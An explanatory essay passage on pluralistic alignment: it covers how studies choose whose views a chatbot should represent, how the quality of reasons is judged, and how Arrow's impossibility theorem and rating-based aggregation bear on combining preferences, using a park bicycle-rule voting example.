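Somebody has to decide which answers a chatbot should include. Poole-Dayan and colleagues let participants' votes define the viewpoints instead of leaving that to developers. But the 1,208 participants answered three questions each, so only about 60 people answered each question, and all of them were English speakers in the United States. Any view that none of those 60 people held was left out. That would be a serious gap for a legal rule, because one good lawyer may find a defensible reading that no one in a survey has thought of.

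Wu and Bodhwani want researchers to state whose views they are measuring. Of the 70 works they reviewed, only 29 clearly specified both a kind of pluralism and a group of people to compare the model with. None of the 29 tested whether the model's answers covered the range of views within a particular country or social group.

Judging the quality of reasons raises the same difficulty. Vishwarupe and colleagues required scorers to quote the new reason behind any change they counted as principled. They acknowledge that this favours people who argue as academics do, and that it could treat deference to someone's experience or tradition as giving in. They suggest scoring the same conversation by different standards and reporting how much the results vary. Somebody would still have to choose the standards, and no choice would be neutral. But a company can publish its criteria and let outsiders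 challenge them, much as Jülich proposes for certificates.

### Arrow's theorem

Some choices require a single answer. Suppose the council decides to rewrite the park rule and asks three residents to rank the options.

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ban all bicycles | Allow only children's bicycles | Allow all bicycles |
| Ben | Allow only children's bicycles | Allow all bicycles | Ban all bicycles |
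| Carla | Allow all bicycles | Ban all bicycles | Allow only children's bicycles |

Ana and Carla prefer a full ban to allowing only children's bicycles. Ana and Ben prefer allowing only children's bicycles to allowing all bicycles. But Ben and Carla prefer allowing all bicycles to a full ban. The majority preferences form a cycle, so they do not produce a ranking.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem is not peculiar to majority voting. If there are at least three options, no method of combining people's rankings into a consistent group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

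1. It works whatever rankings people have.
2. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
3. The group's order of two options depends only on how people order those two.
4. No single person's ranking always decides the result.

The theorem is a problem for developers who want to train a chatbot on one ranking that fairly combines everybody's preferences. Sorensen and colleagues also cite an argument by Mishra that training on human ratings with a single objective cannot satisfy certain democratic requirements. But none of their three designs needs a combined ranking. A chatbot can describe several views, speak from a chosen one, or reproduce the spread of views without deciding which is best for the group. The theorem also does not apply when there are only two options, such as whether or not the existing rule covers bicycles.

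When a group has to choose, it can avoid the theorem's limits by using more information than rankings. Suppose the three residents rate each option from 0 to 1. A full ban gets 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and a separate cycle path gets 0.6 from everyone. The ban has the higher average, 0.63 against 0.60, but the path is much better for the least satisfied resident. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of formulas that runs from maximising the average to maximising the lowest rating. All of them assume that one person's 0.6 means the same as another's, which may be false.

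A system can calculate the result under each formula, but it cannot determine from the ratings alone which formula is fair. If the council used a system to decide between the ban and the cycle path, the council would have to choose the formula and defend that choice to the residents who lost.
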